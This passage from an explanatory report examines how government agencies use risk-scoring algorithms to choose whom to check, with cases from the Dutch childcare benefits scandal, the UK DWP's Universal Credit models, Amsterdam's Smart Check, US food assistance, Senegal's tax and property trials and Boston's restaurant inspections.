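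Most of the victims seem to have come to officials' attention by some route other than the model. If officials received 100 of its cases a month, it selected at most 8,400 applications between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The comparison is rough, because some of these parents may not have qualified as victims, and the number of selected applications could be higher if officials really checked everything that scored above 0.8. Amnesty International, whose report is mainly about the model, treats it as a small but important part of the scandal.

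The model matters more in explaining who suffered. If the office had checked parents at random, the repayment rule would still have ruined some of them, but foreign parents would have been no more likely to be checked than Dutch parents in the same circumstances. Removing the citizenship indicator would have reduced that inequality, but it would not have helped a Dutch mother who lost €12,000 over €100.

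### Fines, inquiries and compensation

In November 2021 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three violations of data protection law. The benefits division had kept Dutch parents' second nationalities on file without needing them, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organized fraud. The minister accepted all the findings and said foreign parents should never have faced a higher chance of being checked. In April 2022 the authority fined the ministry another €3.7 million over the fraud register.

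Neither fine covered the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which caused so much of the financial damage, because a data protection authority can judge how an office uses personal data but not whether its repayment demands are fair. A parliamentary committee, taking a wider view, concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the February 2024 report of a fuller parliamentary inquiry, held parliament, the government and the courts all responsible. That conclusion fits the history of the repayment rule much better than blaming a faulty algorithm does.

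The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 who had come forward. Checking each family's losses was so complicated that some parents faced a wait of years. Amnesty International also objected that the scheme did not specifically compensate parents for discrimination.

The authority remains concerned about other agencies after the scandal. In its annual report for 2023, it said that "very little has changed" and that government bodies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

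### Did officials trust the computer too much?

Automation bias and selective adherence are both possible explanations for what the officials did. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both in three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

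| Experiment | Participants | More adherence to an algorithm than to a human expert? | More adherence when the advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so none found automation bias. This is fairly strong evidence that calling a source of advice an "algorithm" does not make people more likely to follow it in a task like this. It is weaker evidence that people treat advice critically, because the results would have been the same if participants had given too much weight to both the algorithm and the expert.

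In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human, so this bias seems to affect how people take advice in general.

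This pattern did not appear among civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits scandal, which had just been in the news, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have been less prone to selective adherence before the scandal, or the effect in the second experiment may have been partly due to chance. Telling these explanations apart would have required running the same test on civil servants a few years earlier.

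A study of Dutch police officers, *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), is consistent with the second experiment, although it did not involve ethnic stereotypes. Officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

Selective adherence could have played a part in the benefits office. Officials who reviewed a selected application could see the applicant's nationality, which was legitimate because nationality affects the right to benefit. An official who already believed that foreigners cheat might have readily accepted a high score for a Ghanaian mother but looked for an innocent explanation when a Dutch mother scored as high. The Ghanaian mother's citizenship would then have counted against her twice, since it had already raised her score. To find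 out whether this happened, researchers would need to compare how often officials cleared Dutch and foreign parents with the same score.

But the results are hard to apply to the officials, whose situation was different. Participants had contrary evidence in front of them, whereas an official received a suspicious file and had to look for evidence that it was fine. Participants also had no recovery targets to meet. And the experiments cover only the decision whether to accept advice. They can't explain why the office retrieved data on 6,047 Ghanaians without any algorithm advising it to, or why officials made parents repay everything, which they thought the law required.

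The police study also raises doubts about an obvious remedy, telling officials why the model selected a case. In the benefits office, a list of reasons would have saved time and might have spared some parents a search through all their paperwork. It would also have shown officials that the model counted foreign citizenship as a risk. Some might have objected, and the office would have had to defend the indicator years before its regulator asked about it, but officials who already believed that foreign citizens were a greater risk probably would not have objected.

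## British and other welfare agencies: when the algorithm chooses whom to check

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals had been right. Lilian Greenwood, answering for DWP, gave no numbers but said it did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The next month DWP's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, disclosed a limited live test of a model that helps staff choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. DWP said staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

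### How both statements can be true

The October answer depends on the word "directly" and on what DWP counts as a fraud investigation. The model in the November test helps to pick claims for a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether someone is receiving the right amount. Civil Service World's *DWP taskforce hits £1bn savings milestone by spotting overpayments* quotes DWP as saying that these reviews are not "designed to detect attempts to deceive". But a reviewer who suspects fraud passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. A model can therefore start a process that ends in a fraud investigation without directly referring anyone, because a person makes the referral.

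Greenwood also described only what DWP does now, although Spencer had asked about investigations since 2023. DWP could have told Spencer how many requests for benefit advances staff had rejected after a machine-learning model flagged them. It had used the model since May 2022, and the number was about 7,000 over three years, according to a letter to MPs from the permanent secretary at the time, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*.

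DWP was using computers to choose claims for review well before November. In 2022 it began by reviewing random claims, then tried risk rules and planned to compare the two to find "the most lucrative", according to the UC Programme Board's *Targeted Case Review* (2022). By 2025 simple automated rules selected most claims, with some still picked at random. The National Audit Office also mentioned that a machine-learning model was being developed to help detect and correct errors in Universal Credit. This is probably the model DWP is now testing, and it may change who gets a review without changing what the review involves.

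### What a review asks of a claimant

The reviewer, whom DWP calls an agent, first looks through the claim and asks for evidence through the claimant's online account. The claimant has two weeks to provide it, mostly by uploading documents, and DWP may suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. The agent then interviews her by phone, closes the review and arranges to correct any overpayment or underpayment. Agents can send reminders, pause a review if someone is in hospital, or call first if they are worried about a claimant's welfare.

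By January 2025, about 2,600 of the roughly 6,000 agents who read the documents worked for a private contractor, TP. They are not authorized to decide what someone is entitled to, so they hand any claim that needs a decision to DWP staff.

DWP completed 923,630 reviews in the year to March 2025, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Each agent was finishing slightly more than one case a day, so a full year at that staffing level would produce well over a million reviews. Since the program began, 21 percent of reviews had found an incorrect payment, including underpayments. In the latest year, about 736,000 reviews found nothing wrong. If the claimant in each of these spent four hours finding documents and talking to an agent, people with correct claims spent almost 3 million hours on reviews.

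For some claimants, reviews do more harm than taking up time. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol it calls Jane. DWP had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 lasted 11 months and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. DWP learned that the distress had led her to attempt suicide, but it started another review less than three months later. It is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, so it apologized, then restarted the review in March 2026. That review ended on May 20, and DWP opened a third on November 12, again less than six months later.

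Jane's case shows that a fair decision at the end of a review can do little for someone whom the review itself is harming. DWP eventually told her that it would not review her again, which was a decision about whom to check rather than about her entitlement. The case does not show that an algorithm selected her badly, since the article does not explain how DWP selected her and the first review did lead to a repayment demand.

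There is little evidence about ordinary reviews. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had been through one, in what they call the first empirical study of the program. They think it raises significant questions about how DWP can keep the process fair, but 22 interviews can't show how common bad experiences are.

### Why perfect officials would not solve the problem

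Being selected for a check can also leave people without money before an official has found anything wrong. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents whose Universal Credit DWP had suspended. Stevens explains in *Risky business* that a separate Risk Review Team was handling claims flagged as a high fraud risk, and that one suspension lasted 11 months. Even if an official eventually decided that such a claim was correct and paid the arrears, the claimant would still have had to find the rent in the meantime.

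Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, later told MPs that the department had stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by its AI fraud detector, after complaints from claimants and politicians, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. The change removed much of the harm of being flagged but did not make the flags more accurate. The charity Z2K welcomed it but told the Big Issue that suspensions by the review team could still last for months.

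Even without suspensions, selection can distribute checks unfairly in a way that officials cannot correct. Two hypothetical towns each have 10,000 claimants, 1,000 of whom have an incorrect claim. A rule sends agents 2,000 claims from the first town and 1,000 from the second, and within each town it picks no better than chance. If the agents judge every claim they receive correctly, they find 200 incorrect claims in the first town and 100 in the second. They also put 1,800 people with correct claims through a review in the first town, compared with 900 in the second.

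The hit rate is 10 percent in both towns, so comparing hit rates would not reveal the difference. The raw totals would be misleading, because two-thirds of the recorded errors come from the first town. A manager who didn't know how the claims were chosen might conclude that people there are less honest. A model trained on those totals could be wrong in the same way, as may have happened with foreign parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

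DWP's own equality analysis found that people with certain characteristics protected by discrimination law were overrepresented among those it reviewed. DWP said these people's claims are more likely to contain errors in some circumstances, and concluded that the targeting was justified because it finds more errors.

### The model for benefit advances

New claimants usually wait several weeks for their first Universal Credit payment and can ask for an advance to cover the gap. DWP's longest-running machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk. If the score is above a cut-off, the software pauses the advance and sends the request to a caseworker, who looks at the evidence and approves or rejects it.

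DWP designed this process to prevent automation bias. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, caseworkers see no score and do not know the model made the referral, and DWP mixes in some requests the model rated as low risk. This is a better safeguard than telling officials to think for themselves, because they can't defer to a score they don't see. Caseworkers' rejections are also fairly good evidence of whether the model was right, since the score could not have influenced them.

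The process does less to protect people from being picked in the first place. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) contains a fuller analysis, which gives two ratios for each group relative to a comparison group. The first is how likely the model was to refer a request, and the second is how likely a caseworker was to reject a referred request.

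The last column below shows what these ratios could mean for honest claimants. It assumes that for every 10,000 requests from the comparison group, the model refers 100 and caseworkers reject 50 of them. These base figures are invented, because DWP's analysis gives only ratios.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct | Legitimate requests checked per 10,000 |
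|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any comparison group | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 66 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 199 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 117 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 73 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 27 |

The model failed most clearly with people aged 55 to 65. It referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, although referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct. The referral ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the requests.

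The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals and, as with the claims from the two towns, the referrals were correct about equally often for both groups. A fraud manager could argue that checks on foreigners are just as productive, but an innocent foreign claimant could object that she is still more than twice as likely to have her advance delayed. The National Audit Office describes non-UK nationals as over-referred, and DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparity.

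The model can produce this result without using nationality. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, examined confidential information from DWP and was satisfied that nationality was not one of the model's risk factors (IMA, 2026). Other facts about a claim that raise the score may be more common among foreigners. The Dutch tax office's model, by contrast, did use citizenship.

DWP's fairness test is also a poor way to judge who is being checked needlessly. It treats a result as good if both ratios point the same way, so couples pass because the model refers them less often and those referrals are less likely to be correct. A referral of a couple was correct only about a quarter as often as a referral of a single person. In the table, more couples than single people with legitimate requests are checked, even though the model refers fewer couples overall. That result depends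 on the invented base figures and would reverse if fewer than about 21 percent of single people's referrals were correct.

DWP could examine only one of the nine characteristics that discrimination law protects, age. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about the other eight, so the analysis can't rule out large disparities by race, sex or disability.

DWP concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern, partly because a person always decides and partly because the check delays a legitimate advance by a median of one day. That is a small burden for most people, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. It also covers only requests that caseworkers approved, so it may leave out people who couldn't produce the right document before the caseworker decided.

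The model's benefits are small too. According to Schofield, it saved less than £5 million in three years. The National Audit Office reports that DWP has no estimate of what the model cost. DWP had other controls on advances, and Schofield attributed a much larger reduction in fraud to all of them together.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to remove bias from a model before using it, and then abandoned the model. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project's history in 2025. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and choose them more accurately than its caseworkers did. Its model, Smart Check, scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and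 chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. They also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

In early tests the model wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the designers gave different weights to the past cases it learned from. This largely fixed the problem on the old data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias was in the opposite direction, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the applications that deserved an investigation, and the city ended the project.

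One likely reason is that the model had learned from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, and they were a different mix from the new applicants. This is the selective labels problem again, and reweighting the old cases can't add information about people nobody investigated. The pilot was also short, so chance may explain some of the reversal. But the safeguards worked where it mattered most, because the city had set the model's targets in advance and stopped when it missed them.

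### Food assistance in the United States

American states have much less reason to stop. The federal government used to pay the full cost of food assistance benefits. Under a new federal law, most states that make errors in at least 6 percent of this spending will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, and 35 states could have to contribute. For a state that distributes $1 billion a year in benefits, the lowest share would be $50 million.

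Software is cheap by comparison. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives possible errors a risk score so that caseworkers can deal with the most likely ones first. West Virginia is buying the same technology, and Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning. Michigan's tool checks cases before staff approve them. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review, but officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested.

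Catching an overpayment before the money goes out can help claimants, who would otherwise have to repay it. But the federal government's main error rate counts only overpayments and underpayments, not eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. If a caseworker asks a flagged family with irregular wages for another month of pay slips, the family may give up. That would not raise the state's error rate, and the rate could fall if families with complicated incomes drop out.

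Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions, and Nevada's officials say their system has not caused wrongful denials or delays. Michigan has reason to be careful, since an earlier system there wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. Keeping a caseworker in charge should prevent a repeat, but it does less to change the incentive, because the caseworker's agency pays for only one of the two kinds of mistake.

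### Is targeting better than the alternatives?

The agencies' best argument is that they have to choose whom to check somehow. DWP estimates that it overpaid 9.7 percent of Universal Credit spending in the year to March 2025, so doing nothing would be expensive, but it can't review everyone in depth. Without a model or a set of rules, it would have to choose at random or rely on tips and staff hunches, which can be prejudiced too. DWP also used to require everyone claiming an advance to attend an appointment in person before it paid them, and checking only a minority spares most of them the trip.

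Tools vary in how well they choose whom to check compared with the alternatives. Amsterdam's model did no better than caseworkers. DWP's advances model did much better than chance, since caseworkers found fraud 2.9 times as often in the requests it flagged as in a control sample.

DWP's own figures conflict on whether targeting works in the much larger program of case reviews. In its equality analysis, DWP claimed that targeting raises the share of claims found to have errors by about 12 percentage points. But in the year to March 2025, reviews found an incorrect payment in 20 percent of cases, while DWP found errors in 24 percent of a random sample of claims checked for its annual statistics. At face value, random selection would have worked better. DWP reasonably told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10 pence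 or more while the reviews look for larger ones.

The case for targeting depends on which comparison is right. The reviews found 187,800 incorrect claims that year. If targeting added 12 points, random reviews would have found errors in about 8 percent of claims, and DWP would have needed about 2.3 million reviews to find as many. Targeting would then have spared 1.4 million people a review, which is a strong argument in its favor. If random reviews would have found errors in 24 percent of claims, about 780,000 would have been enough. DWP would then have reviewed 140,000 more people than random selection required, though targeting may have found more money.

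DWP could easily settle this, because it still selects some reviews at random. It would only need to publish how often random and targeted reviews each find an error, and how large the errors are. The new model should also have to pass that comparison before DWP expands its use.

The reviews seem to pay for themselves. They cost about £358 million over three years, or £311 each, and DWP expects them to save £1.17 billion, though much of that is an estimate of future overpayments prevented. Neither figure includes claimants' time or distress. If DWP counted these, it might still review people with large suspected errors, but it would have less reason to review someone like Jane three times in just over two years.

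DWP also plans to ask claimants to confirm their details periodically, which doesn't require a model to choose people. The reviews showed that many errors arise because claimants don't regularly report changes in their lives. DWP expects the measure to save around £1 billion over five years. Someone will still have to decide which answers to check, but claimants will have had a chance to correct a mistake before anyone treats them as a risk.

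## Senegal's tax auditors and Boston's restaurant inspectors: field trials of machine-made inspection lists

When DWP's model refers a benefit advance to a caseworker, she can't leave the case alone, because the money stays on hold until she decides. Tax auditors and restaurant inspectors usually have more cases than they can finish, so they can often choose which ones to open and how thoroughly to examine them. In Senegal, tax inspectors carried out fewer of the audits an algorithm chose than of those they chose themselves, and the algorithm's audits found 47 percent less evasion. In Boston, health inspectors skipped most of the restaurants that only an algorithm had put on their lists, although the ones they visited had more violations than those the inspectors chose themselves.

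### How Senegal's risk score worked

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors and their managers chose which firms to audit. Each inspector proposed firms for desk audits, which she carried out alone from her office. Each tax unit also proposed firms for full audits, in which a team visits the premises and can request information for up to a year. Inspectors followed rules of thumb, such as avoiding small firms and those a colleague had recently audited, but had no formula. When registering the trial in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) noted that inspectors' private information could be valuable but that relying on it could lead to discrimination.

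From 2018 an algorithm chose about half of the audits in the participating tax centers. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*) built its risk score by merging firms' tax declarations with records from customs, government contracts and, in later years, the firms' trading partners. The score gives points for discrepancies, where a firm's declaration conflicts with these other records, and for anomalies, where a firm looks unusual compared with others of similar size in the same sector. Discrepancies count for more because an anomaly, such as a very low profit margin, may only mean that business is bad.

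Suppose a hardware importer declares sales of 400 million CFA francs (about $800,000) in a year when customs recorded 600 million francs of imports. The gap puts the firm in the second-highest tenth for this kind of discrepancy, so it gets 9 points out of 10. Its profit margin is in the most suspicious tenth for similar firms, which adds 1 point. If discrepancies count double, the firm scores 19 for the year (9 × 2 + 1). The algorithm adds the scores for four years, giving recent years slightly more weight. It then ranks the firms in each tax center and usually selects the same number from the top as the inspectors had chosen.

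The researchers set the weights by judgment because Senegal had few digitized records of past audits to train a machine-learning model on, and because they wanted a formula that inspectors could understand. A machine-learning model they tried early on predicted past evasion only about as well as the simple indicators.

The spreadsheets labelled firms that inspectors had not chosen themselves "New methods", so inspectors knew which ones they were. The label also covered a few desk audits that the researchers had picked at random. The researchers shuffled each inspector's list, and the head of the tax authority urged staff to follow the order, but the researchers could not enforce it. The law also barred the authority from paying inspectors more for working on the algorithm's cases.

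### Fewer audits, less evasion

Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had chosen it, according to Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. The algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

These latest figures differ a lot from those the same team released in September 2025. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit rate 18 points lower for the algorithm's cases than for the inspectors', and 89 percent less detected evasion. For every 100 francs of evasion detected in the inspectors' cases, the algorithm's cases produced 11 francs under the old estimate and 53 under the new one.

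The revision came around the time World Bank reviewers were checking whether the researchers' code reproduced their results. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, report that every table and figure in the main text matched on the third submission, in January 2026. The researchers may have corrected something during this process, but neither the review nor the new abstract explains the change.

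The estimate had changed before. In an abstract, Brockmeyer (2024) wrote that the two methods detected a similar amount of evasion. The 2022 paper used incomplete records, which the team planned to replace with audit results they were digitizing by hand. The finding that inspectors neglected the algorithm's cases appears in every version, so it is more reliable than the estimated gap in detected evasion.

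The result on cost-effectiveness is less obvious than it sounds, because the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff, according to Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract. If that still holds in the newer data, the savings were too small to make up for the evasion the audits missed.

It is also unsurprising that corruption did not fall. The algorithm limited inspectors' power to choose firms, but the same inspectors still carried out the audits and could ask for a bribe during one, however the firm had been chosen.

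### Did the algorithm choose badly, or did inspectors try less hard?

Part of the shortfall probably comes from audits that were never carried out. In a hypothetical example, inspectors carry out 70 percent of the audits they chose themselves and 53 percent of the same number chosen by the algorithm. If every completed audit found the same amount, the algorithm's list would uncover 24 percent less evasion. For it to uncover 47 percent less, its completed audits would also have to find about 30 percent less on average. This assumes that the 47 percent figure counts a skipped audit as finding nothing.

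Firm size could account for most of the remaining 30 percent. Inspectors chose firms whose declared sales were, on average, at least 50 percent larger than those of the firms the score chose. If two firms hide the same share of their sales, an audit of the smaller one finds less money even though its owner is no more honest. The score treated low declared sales as a warning sign, which steered it toward smaller firms, and it was not designed to find the most money. The designers could have chosen a different target, as the invented benefits office did when it switched from errors of any size to large ones.

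But a better formula might not have closed the gap. Brockmeyer and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They think the results fit with inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Records from customs and other outside sources covered only about 28 percent of taxpayers, so for most firms there was little to check the declaration against when calculating the score. However, the researchers know about evasion only at audited firms (the selective labels problem), and an algorithm might do better among firms that inspectors had always ignored.

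Bachas and colleagues found that inspectors and the algorithm rarely chose the same firms. If inspectors found more evasion at firms with lower scores, either the score must leave out much of what makes a firm worth auditing, or inspectors must have searched harder in the cases they chose themselves.

The evidence that inspectors were reluctant is fairly good. Brockmeyer reported that observable differences between the firms could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. Inspectors may have known something about those firms that was not in the data. They may also have preferred cases where they already had a suspicion to follow, since a high score does not show where in the accounts to look.

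It is harder to tell whether the inspectors also put less effort into the audits they carried out. A fast audit with few staff could mean that the firm was small and simple, or that the inspectors gave up early. The randomly chosen desk audits offer a partial test, because inspectors could not distinguish them from the algorithm's cases and had no reason to favor either group. If inspectors found more evasion in the algorithm's cases than in the random ones, the score contained useful information, whatever they thought of it.

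The IGC, an economic research center in London, concludes that the main obstacle was getting officials to carry out the audits. That explains the 17-point difference, but the algorithm probably missed some evasion because it tended to select smaller firms, and it would still miss that evasion if inspectors completed every audit on the list. The IGC also reports that firms rated the algorithm's audits less positively than those the inspectors chose.

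Its review describes a different problem in an Indian state, where a machine-learning model accurately identified "ghost" firms but did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model had learned from proxies that did not match the violations officials could legally act on, so more willing inspectors would not have solved the problem.

### An algorithm that values property in Dakar

Another study of property tax in Senegal's capital reached nearly the opposite result. The tax depends on a property's annual rental value, but most rental agreements are informal and the government has almost no records of prices. Between 2021 and 2023, the government sent 268 temporary employees, who had four days of training, to register and value properties.

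In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighborhoods into two equal groups. In one group, officials asked occupants about rent and used their own judgment if the answer seemed unrealistic or nobody was home. In the other, they entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the state of the fence and the quality of the windows. An algorithm combined these with the building's location and its size on satellite images to estimate its value. Officials did not see this estimate. The researchers also calculated what an algorithm would have estimated without the officials' entries.

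They compared all three with valuations by licensed assessors, who charge ten times as much per day as the government pays field officials. The table shows how much each algorithm reduced the average gap between the official value and the assessors' value, and the tax rate that owners of the most expensive fifth of properties would then face.

| Valuation method | Reduction in the gap | Tax rate for the most expensive fifth |
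|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | – | 1.7% |
| Algorithm using officials' entries | 45% | 5.2% |
| Algorithm without officials' entries | 56% | 6.6% |
| Rate implied by the tax code | – | 8.6% |

Officials undervalued expensive properties so much that the tax became regressive. The cheapest fifth of properties faced a rate of 3.8 percent, more than twice the rate for the most expensive fifth. The owner of a villa that would rent for 20 million francs a year owes 340,000 francs at 1.7 percent and 1.32 million at 6.6 percent. Owners of similar properties also got very different bills, and which official visited explained about a third of the variation in the gap.

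The algorithm that didn't use officials' entries did better in the field, although it had done slightly worse in tests on the assessors' data. Officials had entered some features wrongly, which distorted the other algorithm's estimates. Officials therefore still exercised street-level discretion through data entry, as Jorna and Wagenaar had found among Dutch officials, but here it seems to have come from error more than strategy.

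Knebelmann and colleagues tested whether officials were undervaluing villas in return for bribes. They asked officials to value properties from photographs, where the officials had nothing to gain from a low figure. The officials still undervalued expensive properties. In the field, the pattern was similar whether or not they had spoken to the owner. The officials apparently did not know what expensive properties were worth. They were also biased, giving the same photographed property a 31 percent lower value if the description said the owner was retired.

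The result assumes that the assessors' valuations are correct, but the algorithm also learned from assessors' valuations, which could favor it if assessors tend to make the same mistakes. The algorithm still beat the officials when the researchers rebuilt it with property values from their own surveys. Officials did better only on the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving those properties to officials if the government wants to protect owners of cheap homes from inflated bills.

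It is less certain that people would accept an algorithm. Officials supported using one. Taxpayers who saw a hypothetical bill were about as willing to pay it whether an official or an algorithm had set the value, and they slightly preferred the algorithm once they learned that it made the tax more equitable. However, these comparisons kept the amount of the bill the same. Using the algorithm without officials' entries raised the total assessed by 68 percent, and taxpayers who accept an algorithm may still object to a much larger bill.

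Knebelmann and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ from the audit trial's. The tax auditors were highly skilled, unlike the temporary staff who valued properties. The property algorithm could also learn from thousands of expert valuations, while the designers of the audit score had no comparable measure of evasion and relied on international practice.

Another difference is that an algorithm can complete a valuation by itself, but after it chooses firms to audit, an inspector still has to find the evasion.

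### Boston's two algorithms

Boston tried machine-made inspection lists in February and March 2016. Its 20 to 30 health inspectors are supposed to visit each restaurant at least twice a year, but they reached only 40 percent of them. Their main job is to find the restaurants that pose the greatest risk to public health. The city gives 1 point for a minor violation, such as a building defect, 2 points for a critical one, and 5 points for one that can directly cause illness, such as poor refrigeration.

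The simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The more complex one was a machine-learning model that also used reviews, prices and other data from Yelp. It was the runner-up in an open tournament, a type of contest that *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues) describes as a cheap way for cities to obtain algorithms. The city chose it over the winner because it would be easier to operate, according to *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019). The model was expected to make inspections about 40 percent more efficient.

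At the start of each two-week period, inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then gave each inspector a randomly ordered list that combined her top choices with those of the two algorithms, and asked her to work down it. Inspectors knew that the city had used data to add restaurants, but not that an algorithm had ranked them. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a later draft, reports what happened to restaurants that only one method had placed in its top 20.

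| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Richer algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The restaurants picked by both algorithms had far more violations than those the inspectors chose themselves, and the Yelp data added almost nothing to the city's records. The study was too small to rule out a substantial difference between the two algorithms. But two of the researchers had worked for Yelp or advised it, so they had no obvious reason to play down the value of its data.

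Inspectors were half as likely to visit restaurants the algorithms chose as those they chose themselves, and nearly all of them favored their own choices. Their departures from the tool seem to have made the results worse, as with most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study.

The city lost less from this than the table suggests. Suppose the restaurants that inspectors skipped had as many violations as those they visited in the same row. Inspectors would then have found only about 10 percent more violation points by making the same number of visits in the list's random order, because most of the restaurants on it were their own choices. They would have found about 40 percent more by visiting the algorithms' choices first. Most of the potential gain therefore depended on the city's system-level discretion over how to put the lists together.

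That assumption may be wrong, because nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. If inspectors visited only the most promising restaurants the algorithms suggested, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues checked for this and found little sign that inspectors favored restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings. But inspectors who know a neighborhood might pick out the dirtiest kitchens without seeing a ranking, and the check would not detect that.

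### The inspectors' reasons

Inspectors most often said that the lists ignored travel. They tried to visit restaurants close to each other, which the city encouraged as a secondary aim. That is a sensible reason to skip a restaurant across the neighborhood, but inspectors often drove past the nearest restaurant that an algorithm had suggested on the way to one farther off.

Overdue inspections don't explain the inspectors' choices well either. The restaurants that inspectors prioritized had gone 181 days without a visit, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's choices and 153 for the richer one's, and these differences could be due to chance. Among all the listed restaurants, those that inspectors visited had waited only nine days longer than those they skipped. Inspectors also did no better at finding the most serious violations or checking the most popular restaurants.

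Glaeser and colleagues think inspectors relied on their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood, low prices and older restaurants. The restaurants inspectors prioritized had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 to 3.2 years for those the algorithms chose. The differences in the other characteristics were small, so this explanation remains tentative.

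Dislike of algorithms is a weaker explanation, since nobody had told the inspectors that an algorithm had produced the suggestions. They had written down their own plans a few days earlier and may have preferred to follow them. The city had asked in what order they intended to visit restaurants, not where they expected to find the most violations, so some of their apparent errors may reflect convenience.

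The published article, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), is a little less critical of the inspectors. It says that they departed from the recommendations partly to consider the department's other objectives, but finds that these departures did not improve outcomes.

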